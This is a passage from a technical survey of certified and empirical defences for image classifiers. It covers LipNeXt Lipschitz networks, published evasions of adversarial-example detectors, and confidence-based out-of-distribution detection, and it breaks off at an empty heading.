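Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took this last route. The set of all orthogonal matrices is a curved surface, known as the orthogonal manifold, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. They first convert the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix A, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. They then update each weight matrix W by multiplication:

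new W = W × exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always a rotation, so the new W is orthogonal too. Computing the full exponential is slow, but training a large network takes small steps, for which the first few terms of its series are enough. If A describes a rotation by 0.01 radians in the plane, the terms up to A²/2 preserve lengths to about one part in a billion. LipNeXt uses these terms for the smallest steps and adds more for larger ones. Errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the software replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

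Convolutions combine each pixel with its neighbours using a small grid of weights, and earlier Lipschitz networks needed heavy computation to make that operation orthogonal. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its grid has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and, if the weight is −1, flip its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts.

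In each block of LipNeXt, an orthogonal matrix first mixes the channels. A quarter of the channels then shift by one pixel, one sixteenth of the total in each of four directions, and the block reverses the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which is non-linear but cannot move two numbers further apart. Over 32 blocks, the shifts carry information across the image. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% when every channel shifted, perhaps because the network then lost information about position.

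The limit applies at every layer, so the latent features can't move further than the image does either. A certified detector could use this to bound how much an attacker can change its score.

LipNeXt is also practical to train at scale, because it needs only matrix multiplications and shifts and runs reliably in 16-bit arithmetic. The version with two billion weights took 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 graphics cards. BRONet, a convolutional Lipschitz network from 2025 with 86 million weights, took 10.5 minutes.

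### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

| CIFAR-10 network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
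| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt certifies more images at all three radii. AOL does better at 108/255 without generated images, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Training on generated images fixed this, as it does in adversarial training. The largest LipNeXt, with more than seven times as many weights as BRONet, then led it by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but by only 1.3 points at 108/255.

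For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1.

| ImageNet network | Weights | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
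| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The network that gains eight points at radius 1 has about 40 times as many weights as the one it is compared with. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but BRONet with generated images comes within half a point.

Smoothing still has far higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 2022 method that cleans noisy copies with a diffusion model certified 54% of images at radius 1, and the first smoothed classifiers, from 2019, certified 37%. With less noise, the diffusion method certified 71% at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that many at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41%. Hu and colleagues compare their network with smoothing on computation and type of guarantee, but not on accuracy. LipNeXt's advantage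 is that its certificate needs only one run and holds with certainty.

Enlarging the network alone is unlikely to close this gap. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but quadrupling its depth from 32 to 128 blocks added only 0.6 points. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points. At that rate, LipNeXt would need about 25 more doublings to reach 54%. However, Hu and colleagues did not use generated images for ImageNet, and those may help more than extra weights.

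LipNeXt's certificates are also weak against an attacker who may change every colour value, for the same reason as those from Gaussian smoothing. A Euclidean change of 36/255, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, shifts each value by about a tenth of one brightness level.

### Why attention does not fit

LipNeXt uses some design ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, the step that computes, for each part of the input (called a token), a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from products of the tokens, so an attention layer's sensitivity depends on how large the tokens are.

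Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because no single number limits how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. For example, if the input is three tokens that are single numbers, t, s and −s, and all the learned weights are 1, the attention output for the first token is the average of the three numbers, weighted in proportion to exp(t²), exp(ts) and exp(−ts). When t is near zero, a small change in t is multiplied by about (2s² + 1)/3 in the output. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. Pixel values are limited, so one can still find a bound for a particular network, but it may be too large to give a useful radius.

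Researchers have tried replacing the product with a score that changes more slowly. One version uses the squared distance between tokens, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation, which can amplify changes without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. This method therefore can't yet certify the architecture behind the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier under attack, which is a transformer. Smoothing can certify transformers because it uses only the network's outputs.

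### Proofs that run on approximate arithmetic

The theorems behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and code can contain bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.4% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them. A common technique for estimating how much a layer stretches its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the stretch and makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt doesn't rely on that estimate, but it trains with 16-bit numbers, so its Lipschitz constant of 1 depends on how well rounding errors are controlled.

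Verifiers have similar problems. In the 2026 competition, a wrong answer lost fifteen times as many points as a right one earned. The winner still gave one answer that counted as incorrect, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94, including missing counterexamples. Running the network on a claimed attack is an easy way to check it. Claimed proofs are harder to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

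## Detectors that try to flag adversarial images

By 2017, after several failed attempts to make classifiers robust, many researchers had turned to detecting adversarial images. Detection looks easier than correct classification because a detector doesn't have to recover the true label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they had collected from seven recent papers.

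### Ten detectors and three attackers

The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first doesn't know about the detector and tries to fool only the classifier. The second knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training images. The third has all of this information, including the trained detector and the training images.

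Their attack looks for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed budget. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′),

where ℓ measures how far the logit of the attacker's chosen class falls short of the highest other logit, and c sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who knows the detector also includes the detector's score in ℓ. A useful detector would force attackers to make larger changes, so the tests compared the mean ℓ2 length of the change, called the distortion, with and without the detector. Without one, it was 2.05 on MNIST and about 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

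| Detector's signal | Unaware attacker, MNIST | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network that sees the image (two detectors) | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false positives | succeeds with about 10% more distortion on MNIST |
| Second network that sees inner layers | – | 81% caught, 28% false positives | succeeds with 34% more distortion on CIFAR-10 |
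| Principal components of the image | effective | no usable signal | succeeds |
| Classifier limited to the leading components | – | – | succeeds more easily than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false positives | 56% caught, 40% false positives | not needed |
| Statistical test on a batch of images | no usable signal | no usable signal | not needed |
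| Density of training images in the last hidden layer | effective | no usable signal | succeeds with 86% more distortion on MNIST |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | succeeds with 80% more distortion on MNIST, five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | 80% of minimal attacks undone | – | succeeds with no extra distortion |

The figures for principal components of inner layers come from only the first test in a chain. The whole chain rejected more than 90% of normal images.

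The detectors built on a second network fared worst. Carlini and Wagner attacked them by merging the detector and classifier into a single function with an eleventh logit, which was the highest whenever the detector flagged an image. They then ran their usual attack on this function, targeting one of the ten ordinary classes. Attackers without access to the trained detector did almost as well by training their own copy on other images and attacking that. Of the resulting images, 98% also fooled the defender's detector, with only 4% more distortion than the same attack needed against an undefended network.

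Blurring failed for a similar reason. Averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so the attacker can treat the blur as one more layer of the network.

The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the network 30 times with random activations switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first fully informed attack, because its score came from probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, and no value of c balanced the two terms of the attack. Carlini and Wagner then drew a set of fixed random versions of the network and searched for a change that fooled all of them, much as expectation over transformation does. This worked 98% of the time. The change to CIFAR-10 images grew to 1.1 but remained invisible, and dropout was the only one of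 the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken.

### Why MNIST misled

Principal component analysis describes images by the directions in which the training images vary, ordered from most to least variation. On MNIST, adversarial images have far larger coefficients on the last components than normal images do, because of the empty border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 of the 784 components, which together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation, mostly describe that border. An attack that makes a few border pixels slightly positive therefore stands out. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no empty border, so it is not the general property of adversarial examples that it first appeared to be. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by changing only the leading components.

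The density detector was misleading in another way, because its partial success on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-10. It measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label, an early use of the feature distances found in later detectors. To evade it on MNIST, attackers had to make changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more normal than the originals, even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

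Testing against weak attacks also created false confidence in detectors. The detector that uses inner layers caught 99% of adversarial images from two older attacks but only 81% from the stronger one, with many more false positives. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, because a detector can have high accuracy and still reject a large share of normal images.

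### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that needs no training. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers hide their changes in the surplus. The detector works as follows:

1. Classify the image and record the class probabilities p(x).
2. Simplify ("squeeze") the image, by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing, and classify the result.
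3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With several squeezers, keep the largest total.
4. Reject the image if this score is above a threshold chosen on normal images.

Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", and smoothing changes this to 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. A normal photograph whose probabilities go from 95% and 5% to 92% and 8% scores 0.06.

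Reducing the colour depth erases most small changes but enlarges a few. With eight levels instead of 256, brightness values of 100 and 104 both become 109, so an attacker's change from one to the other vanishes. But 90 and 92 lie on either side of a rounding boundary and become 73 and 109, so a difference of 2 grows to 36. An attacker who knows how the colour depth is reduced can look for pixels near these boundaries.

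The detector did well against attackers who didn't know about it. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports 98.8% detection accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the attack used in the re-test above. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists four other attacks that the detector caught when the attackers were unaware of it, and notes that the detector's developers did not consider squeezing reliable for recovering the right label.

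*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) used stronger settings for existing attacks and got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. This probably worked because the detector flags images whose labels change easily, and a stronger attack moves the image far enough into the wrong class that squeezing doesn't change the label.

A newer test suggests that how well feature squeezing works also depends heavily on the type of attack. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested a version with a single smoothing filter on CIFAR-10. It distinguished attacked images from normal ones with 83% accuracy for AutoAttack, 61% for the one-step fast gradient sign method and 54% for a single perturbation added to every image. Guessing would give about 50%. The full set of squeezers might do better.

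### Watching for runs of similar queries

An attacker who lacks the weights and relies on a method such as Square Attack may have to send the model thousands of nearly identical images. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed recording each user's queries and flagging accounts whose queries are unusually close together. Such a detector compares queries with each other and does not judge whether any single image is suspicious. It cannot stop an attacker who has the weights, or one who builds the image on a substitute model and sends it once. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts or make them less alike. In 2023, Ryan Feng and his co-authors adapted existing attacks to evade several such detectors, raising the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%.

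### A good detector implies a good classifier

So many detectors may have failed because detection is inherently hard. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detection can't be much easier than robust classification, at least if computing time is unlimited.

Let D be a classifier that may also reject. It is robust on an original image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label, and if every image within ε of x gets either the right label or a rejection. From D, one can build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input z:

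- If D accepts z, return D's label.
- If D rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for any that D accepts, and return the label of that image. If there are none, guess.

This new classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. To see why, suppose an attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away. If D accepts z, its label is right, because z is within ε of x. If D rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and D accepts it. Whatever accepted image x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

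d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so D's label for x′ is right too. The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes this classifier impractical. An accepted image always exists near z, but the defender doesn't know where, and neural networks are too irregular for gradient descent to guarantee finding it. Trying every combination of three values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ runs of D.

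The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepted an attacked image with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give that same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the attacked one, including the midpoint between it and the original. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is always right. The detector does reject some normal images, so its clean accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

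### Checking claims about detectors

The theorem lets researchers quickly check whether a detector's claimed results at distance ε are plausible by comparing them with the best robust classifier's results at ε/2. If the detector's figure is much higher, either its developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or the attack they tested it with was too weak.

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%, which gives a lower bound on the accuracy claimed. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier much more robust than the best at the time. Feature squeezing had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 1, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 0.5, where the best classifier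 reached 54%. For Lee and colleagues' detector, which uses distances between features, the figure was at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 20/255. That implies a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but even today's best network reaches only about 75% at the smaller distance of 8/255. One detector was claimed to handle changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

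Researchers had tested most detectors of adversarial images only against fixed attacks that didn't take the detector into account. Even passing a test against attacks that do is weak evidence that a detector works. Kevin Roth and his co-authors' 2019 detector passed such a test, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented the detector when they re-tested it in 2020.

Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. An impractically slow classifier might be far more robust than any practical one, which would make a strong detector less surprising. He considers this unlikely because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computation, and the construction needs no extra training data. Results for defences with proofs closely match the factor of two. One method certified 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 as a classifier, and another certified 37% at 8/255 as a detector. The proof requires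 a proper distance, so it doesn't cover stickers and other patches, whose size people usually measure by area.

### A Lipschitz-margin detector

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how far the logits can move relative to the image. Let q be the margin between an image's top two logits. If an attacker changes the label by moving x a distance of at most ε to x′, then

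q(x′) + q(x) ≤ √2 × L × ε.

This is because the original class must lose its whole lead of q(x) over the new class, and the new class must gain a lead of q(x′), all within the distance that the logits can move. Since q(x) is never negative, a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 × L × ε catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever the method. The guarantee requires a valid L for the whole network, and it doesn't limit false positives. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1, the detector rejected 10.5% of normal images at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.

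Half that threshold would be enough to protect every original image that the detector accepts, because the two margins cannot both exceed half the limit. This would reduce the false positive rate at ε = 1 from 95% to 58.5%.

For ordinary pre-trained networks, L is unknown or too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value by running a ten-step gradient attack on the input. Substituting this estimate into their basic test cancels most of the terms, and the detector then rejects an input exactly when the attack changes its label. The attack should succeed on an adversarial image because the original, which has a different label, is always nearby. But most normal images are also easy to attack. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught every attack in the main tests, but it rejected 30% of normal images at ε = 0.1 and 93% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Adversarially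 training the classifier reduced the 93% to 30%.

The guarantee for pre-trained networks is also much weaker. It applies to an attacked image only if the local estimate is at least

(q(x′) + q(x)) / (√2 × ‖x′ − x‖),

which depends on the original x. Researchers can check this in a test, where they have both images, but a deployed detector cannot, and an input that it accepts comes with no guarantee. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 63% to 83% of attacks met the condition. When the attacker sought the largest possible margin for the wrong class, only 3% to 24% did, although the detector still caught all of them. Taking the largest of several local estimates raised the share to at least 96%, at the price of more false positives. This attacker did not directly try to make the detector's ten-step search fail, which would be the obvious next attack.

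### Prime quantization and optimal transport

Kaul and colleagues compare an image's surroundings in a network's latent space with its surroundings in a space of images whose pixel values they have rounded to prime numbers. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for each pixel decides whether the value becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The idea is that an attack moves the image towards another class in latent space, while rounding absorbs much of the change to the pixels. But with four decimal places, rounding is guaranteed to absorb only changes below 0.0018 at best, which is less than half of one brightness level, so most attacks at the usual perturbation budgets still change the rounded image.

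To measure the mismatch, the method takes the image's K nearest neighbours in each space and computes the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two groups. This uses a form of optimal transport to match the groups so that distances within one agree as closely as possible with distances within the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square disagreement that remains. Because the method compares only distances within each group, the two spaces don't need common coordinates.

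The main theorems give an upper limit on this squared distance for normal images and a lower limit for attacked ones:

normal ≤ 4(1 − 1/K)(U₁ + U₂)², attacked ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) × max(0, γ − D)².

U₁ and U₂ are limits on the radius of a normal image's neighbourhood in the two spaces. D is the diameter of the attacked image's neighbourhood in the rounded space, θ is the share of its latent-space neighbours that count as "outer", and γ is the gap in distance between the inner and outer neighbours. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one and the distance estimate is accurate enough, a simple threshold separates normal from attacked images with high probability.

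The theorems do not ensure that the lower limit is higher. The proved separation can be zero, and with many neighbours, γ would have to exceed D by nearly three times U₁ + U₂. The paper's method of bounding γ from normal images never gives a value above U₁, so it cannot establish a large enough gap. The proofs also assume that an attack moves the features by at most a certain amount on average, but guaranteed detection would require a minimum movement. They cover only local neighbourhoods, while the detector in the experiments also uses distances to the centres of clusters of training images. That detector passes six measurements to a trained classifier instead of applying the threshold from the proof.

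The experimental results are better than the theory. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 95% for 12 of 13 attacks, and 86% for blurred images. Against attackers who knew the whole design except the secret bits, accuracy was 84% to 90% on three datasets. A defender can easily replace the bits, so it is reasonable to assume they stay secret, but the paper reports no test against an attacker who has learned them.

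## Confidence scores for out-of-distribution images

A detector for out-of-distribution images can use the probability of the top class, which every classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed rejecting an input when this probability is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and notes that their method was still not easy to beat.

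The probability itself is misleading because softmax exponentiates the logits. With two classes, a logit lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave pure noise an average top probability of 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the score separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for a digit classifier tested on printed letters. The same score also separated the CIFAR-10 classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93.

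### ODIN and the energy score

The top probability depends heavily on the second-highest logit. Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. Its top probability is 0.88. A strange image with one logit of 5 and nine of 0 gets 0.94, so by this measure it looks more familiar than the dog, although its evidence for any class is much weaker.

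ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, corrects this by dividing all the logits by a temperature T, often as high as 1,000, before applying softmax. With K classes and a large T,

top probability ≈ 1/K + (top logit − average logit) / (K × T).

The score now ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. This difference is 8.2 for the dog and 4.5 for the strange image, so the dog correctly ranks higher.

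ODIN also moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then scores the altered image. The fast gradient sign method takes the same kind of step, but to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN's step helps because it tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of out-of-distribution images.

Detectors can be compared by their miss rate, the share of outside images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. For one CIFAR-10 network and crops from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. On a different architecture, the rate fell less in the same test, from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and step size using 1,000 images from each outside dataset. A real user would not have these images, though they report that the choice of tuning images mattered little.

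No temperature can separate two images whose logits differ by a constant, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Take a two-class network that gives one image logits of (5, 3) and another (10, 8). Both have a top probability of 0.88. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) ),

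where z₁ to z_K are the logits. The first image has an energy of −log(e⁵ + e³) ≈ −5.13 and the second −log(e¹⁰ + e⁸) ≈ −10.13. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so the second image looks more normal. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the top logit. Normal images tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal that distinguishes them from out-of-distribution images.

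On a CIFAR-10 network tested against six outside datasets, the energy score lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92, and it fell for textures and house numbers. Much of the gain therefore applies only to the threshold at which the miss rate was measured.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks how common an input is in the training data, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Cross-entropy is the same for logits of (5, 3) and (10, 8), so it does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. This level can also vary between classes for reasons unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026), a detector that uses energy as one component, therefore first subtracts each class's average logit on normal data.

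### Training on outside images

The scores so far use a finished network. Outlier Exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead fine-tunes the network on assorted outside images so that it spreads its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees them. The training error is

cross-entropy on normal images + λ × cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on outside images,

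with λ = 0.5 for image networks. The detector still rejects inputs with a low top probability. Averaged over several outside datasets that played no part in training, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.73 to 0.88 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

The method relies on future outside inputs differing from normal ones in some of the same ways as the training outliers do. They don't have to look alike. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at rejecting emojis. But the variety of the outliers matters. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 to 30 classes of outliers improved detection a lot, while going beyond 50 barely helped. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of input no better than before.

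Liu and colleagues also trained a version to assign low energy to normal images and high energy to outliers. Its average miss rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates normal images from the training outliers. The training objective does not cover inputs unlike either group.

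### Near and far sets in OpenOOD

Researchers used to choose their own out-of-distribution datasets and sometimes tuned their detectors on the test images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 methods under common rules. Images used for tuning and any outliers used in training must come from different classes than the out-of-distribution test images.

The benchmark divides out-of-distribution data into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet covers too many subjects to divide the sets by content in this way, so Zhang and colleagues put the sets that were hardest for detectors in the near group. Part of the gap between near and far scores on ImageNet therefore comes from how the sets were grouped.

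In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) took the median of a confidence score over noisy copies of each image. On an OpenOOD network for ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.72 and 0.83 on the two near-OOD datasets, and between 0.87 and 0.91 on the three far-OOD datasets.

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset, but that data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its training images, generally helped. They also ran a harder test in which the detector had to accept familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as a blurred photo of a dog, while rejecting new classes. All the methods performed poorly on this test.

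Rankings also depend on how the network learned its features. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared networks of similar accuracy, some pretrained on a large general dataset and some trained only on the task. Confidence scores often did worse with pretrained features, while methods that measure how well an input fits the geometry of the training data did better. Their detector, which is of the second kind, computes the gradient of the top logit with respect to some of the weights and checks how much of it lies in directions typical of the training classes. It had the highest average AUROC across six settings and came in the top three in nearly all of them. This is a strong result, but a user would still have to test several methods on their own network.

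### Does low confidence mean novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better confidence scores cannot fix a basic mismatch. The scores measure uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, but detection requires determining whether it belongs to any of them. For example, a network trained only on dogs and cats may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats.

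The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network rightly gives any one label low confidence even though the image is normal. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet networks gave pictures of striped textures confidence scores as high as those for normal images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks, the common output scores had an average miss rate above 60%.

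Using features instead of logits does not solve the problem if the network never learned the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs and cats overlapped in latent space, and a detector based on feature distances reached an AUROC of only 0.54.

Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier on the features of both normal and outside images, which a real detector could not do. Even with a very large pretrained network, the classifier ranked a random normal image and a random outside image in the wrong order more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might use the same features better. The result does show that scale alone had not removed the overlap between the two sets of features.

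They also examine several common remedies:

- Ensembles measure disagreement between networks that fit the same data. More training data reduces this disagreement, even on new classes, so detection can get worse as the classifier gets better.
- An extra "unknown" class works only for unknowns like those in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as unknowns, rejected bottles but not hamsters.
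- Outlier Exposure improved detection on most datasets, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar classes in altered styles.

There is a good reply to half of this argument. Many users only need to know whether to trust the label, not where the image came from, so they can reasonably reject an ambiguous photograph. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed their score to catch misclassified inputs as well as out-of-distribution ones. In related theoretical work, Seleznova and colleagues point out that no detector is best against every possible source of out-of-distribution data, so they instead aim to find the boundary of the region where the model works reliably.

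This reply does not help with the striped textures, which the network labels confidently but always gets wrong. Li and colleagues are right about those, and a confidence score cannot be the only safeguard where new classes are likely.

### What detection has to assume

In 2022, Zhen Fang and co-authors proved that, without assumptions, no method can learn to detect outside inputs from normal data alone. If the same image can come from either the normal source or an outside one, no rule gets every case right. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) considers sources that never overlap. It proves that, in one setting, learning then succeeds only if the learner can choose from essentially every possible rule, while practical networks offer a much narrower choice.

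Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on which rules a learner can choose and found that OOD detection is still not guaranteed to be learnable when normal and outside images don't overlap. Outside images could lie in the spaces between the normal images the learner has seen, no matter how many it has seen.

A learner can reliably detect out-of-distribution images if each one is more than a distance τ from every possible normal image. It accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training image and rejects it otherwise. This rule never accepts an out-of-distribution image, and its false positive rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. If the region of normal images also has a known maximum size, one can calculate in advance how many training images are enough.

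That number may be useless in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and splitting the range of each in half gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells to cover. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of this space, which is one reason to measure distance between features instead of pixels.

Garov and Chaudhuri found two other assumptions that can replace the gap, provided the sources still do not overlap:

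- The density of either the normal or the outside data changes smoothly, at a limited rate. The number of training images is again known in advance if the normal region has a known maximum size.
- The normal region is convex, so that every point between two normal images is also normal, and the normal data have a density. The learner succeeds eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many images it will need.

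They suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have favourable properties of this kind. Near out-of-distribution sets are hard for a similar reason, since a small gap requires covering the normal region much more densely.

### Red ink and black ink

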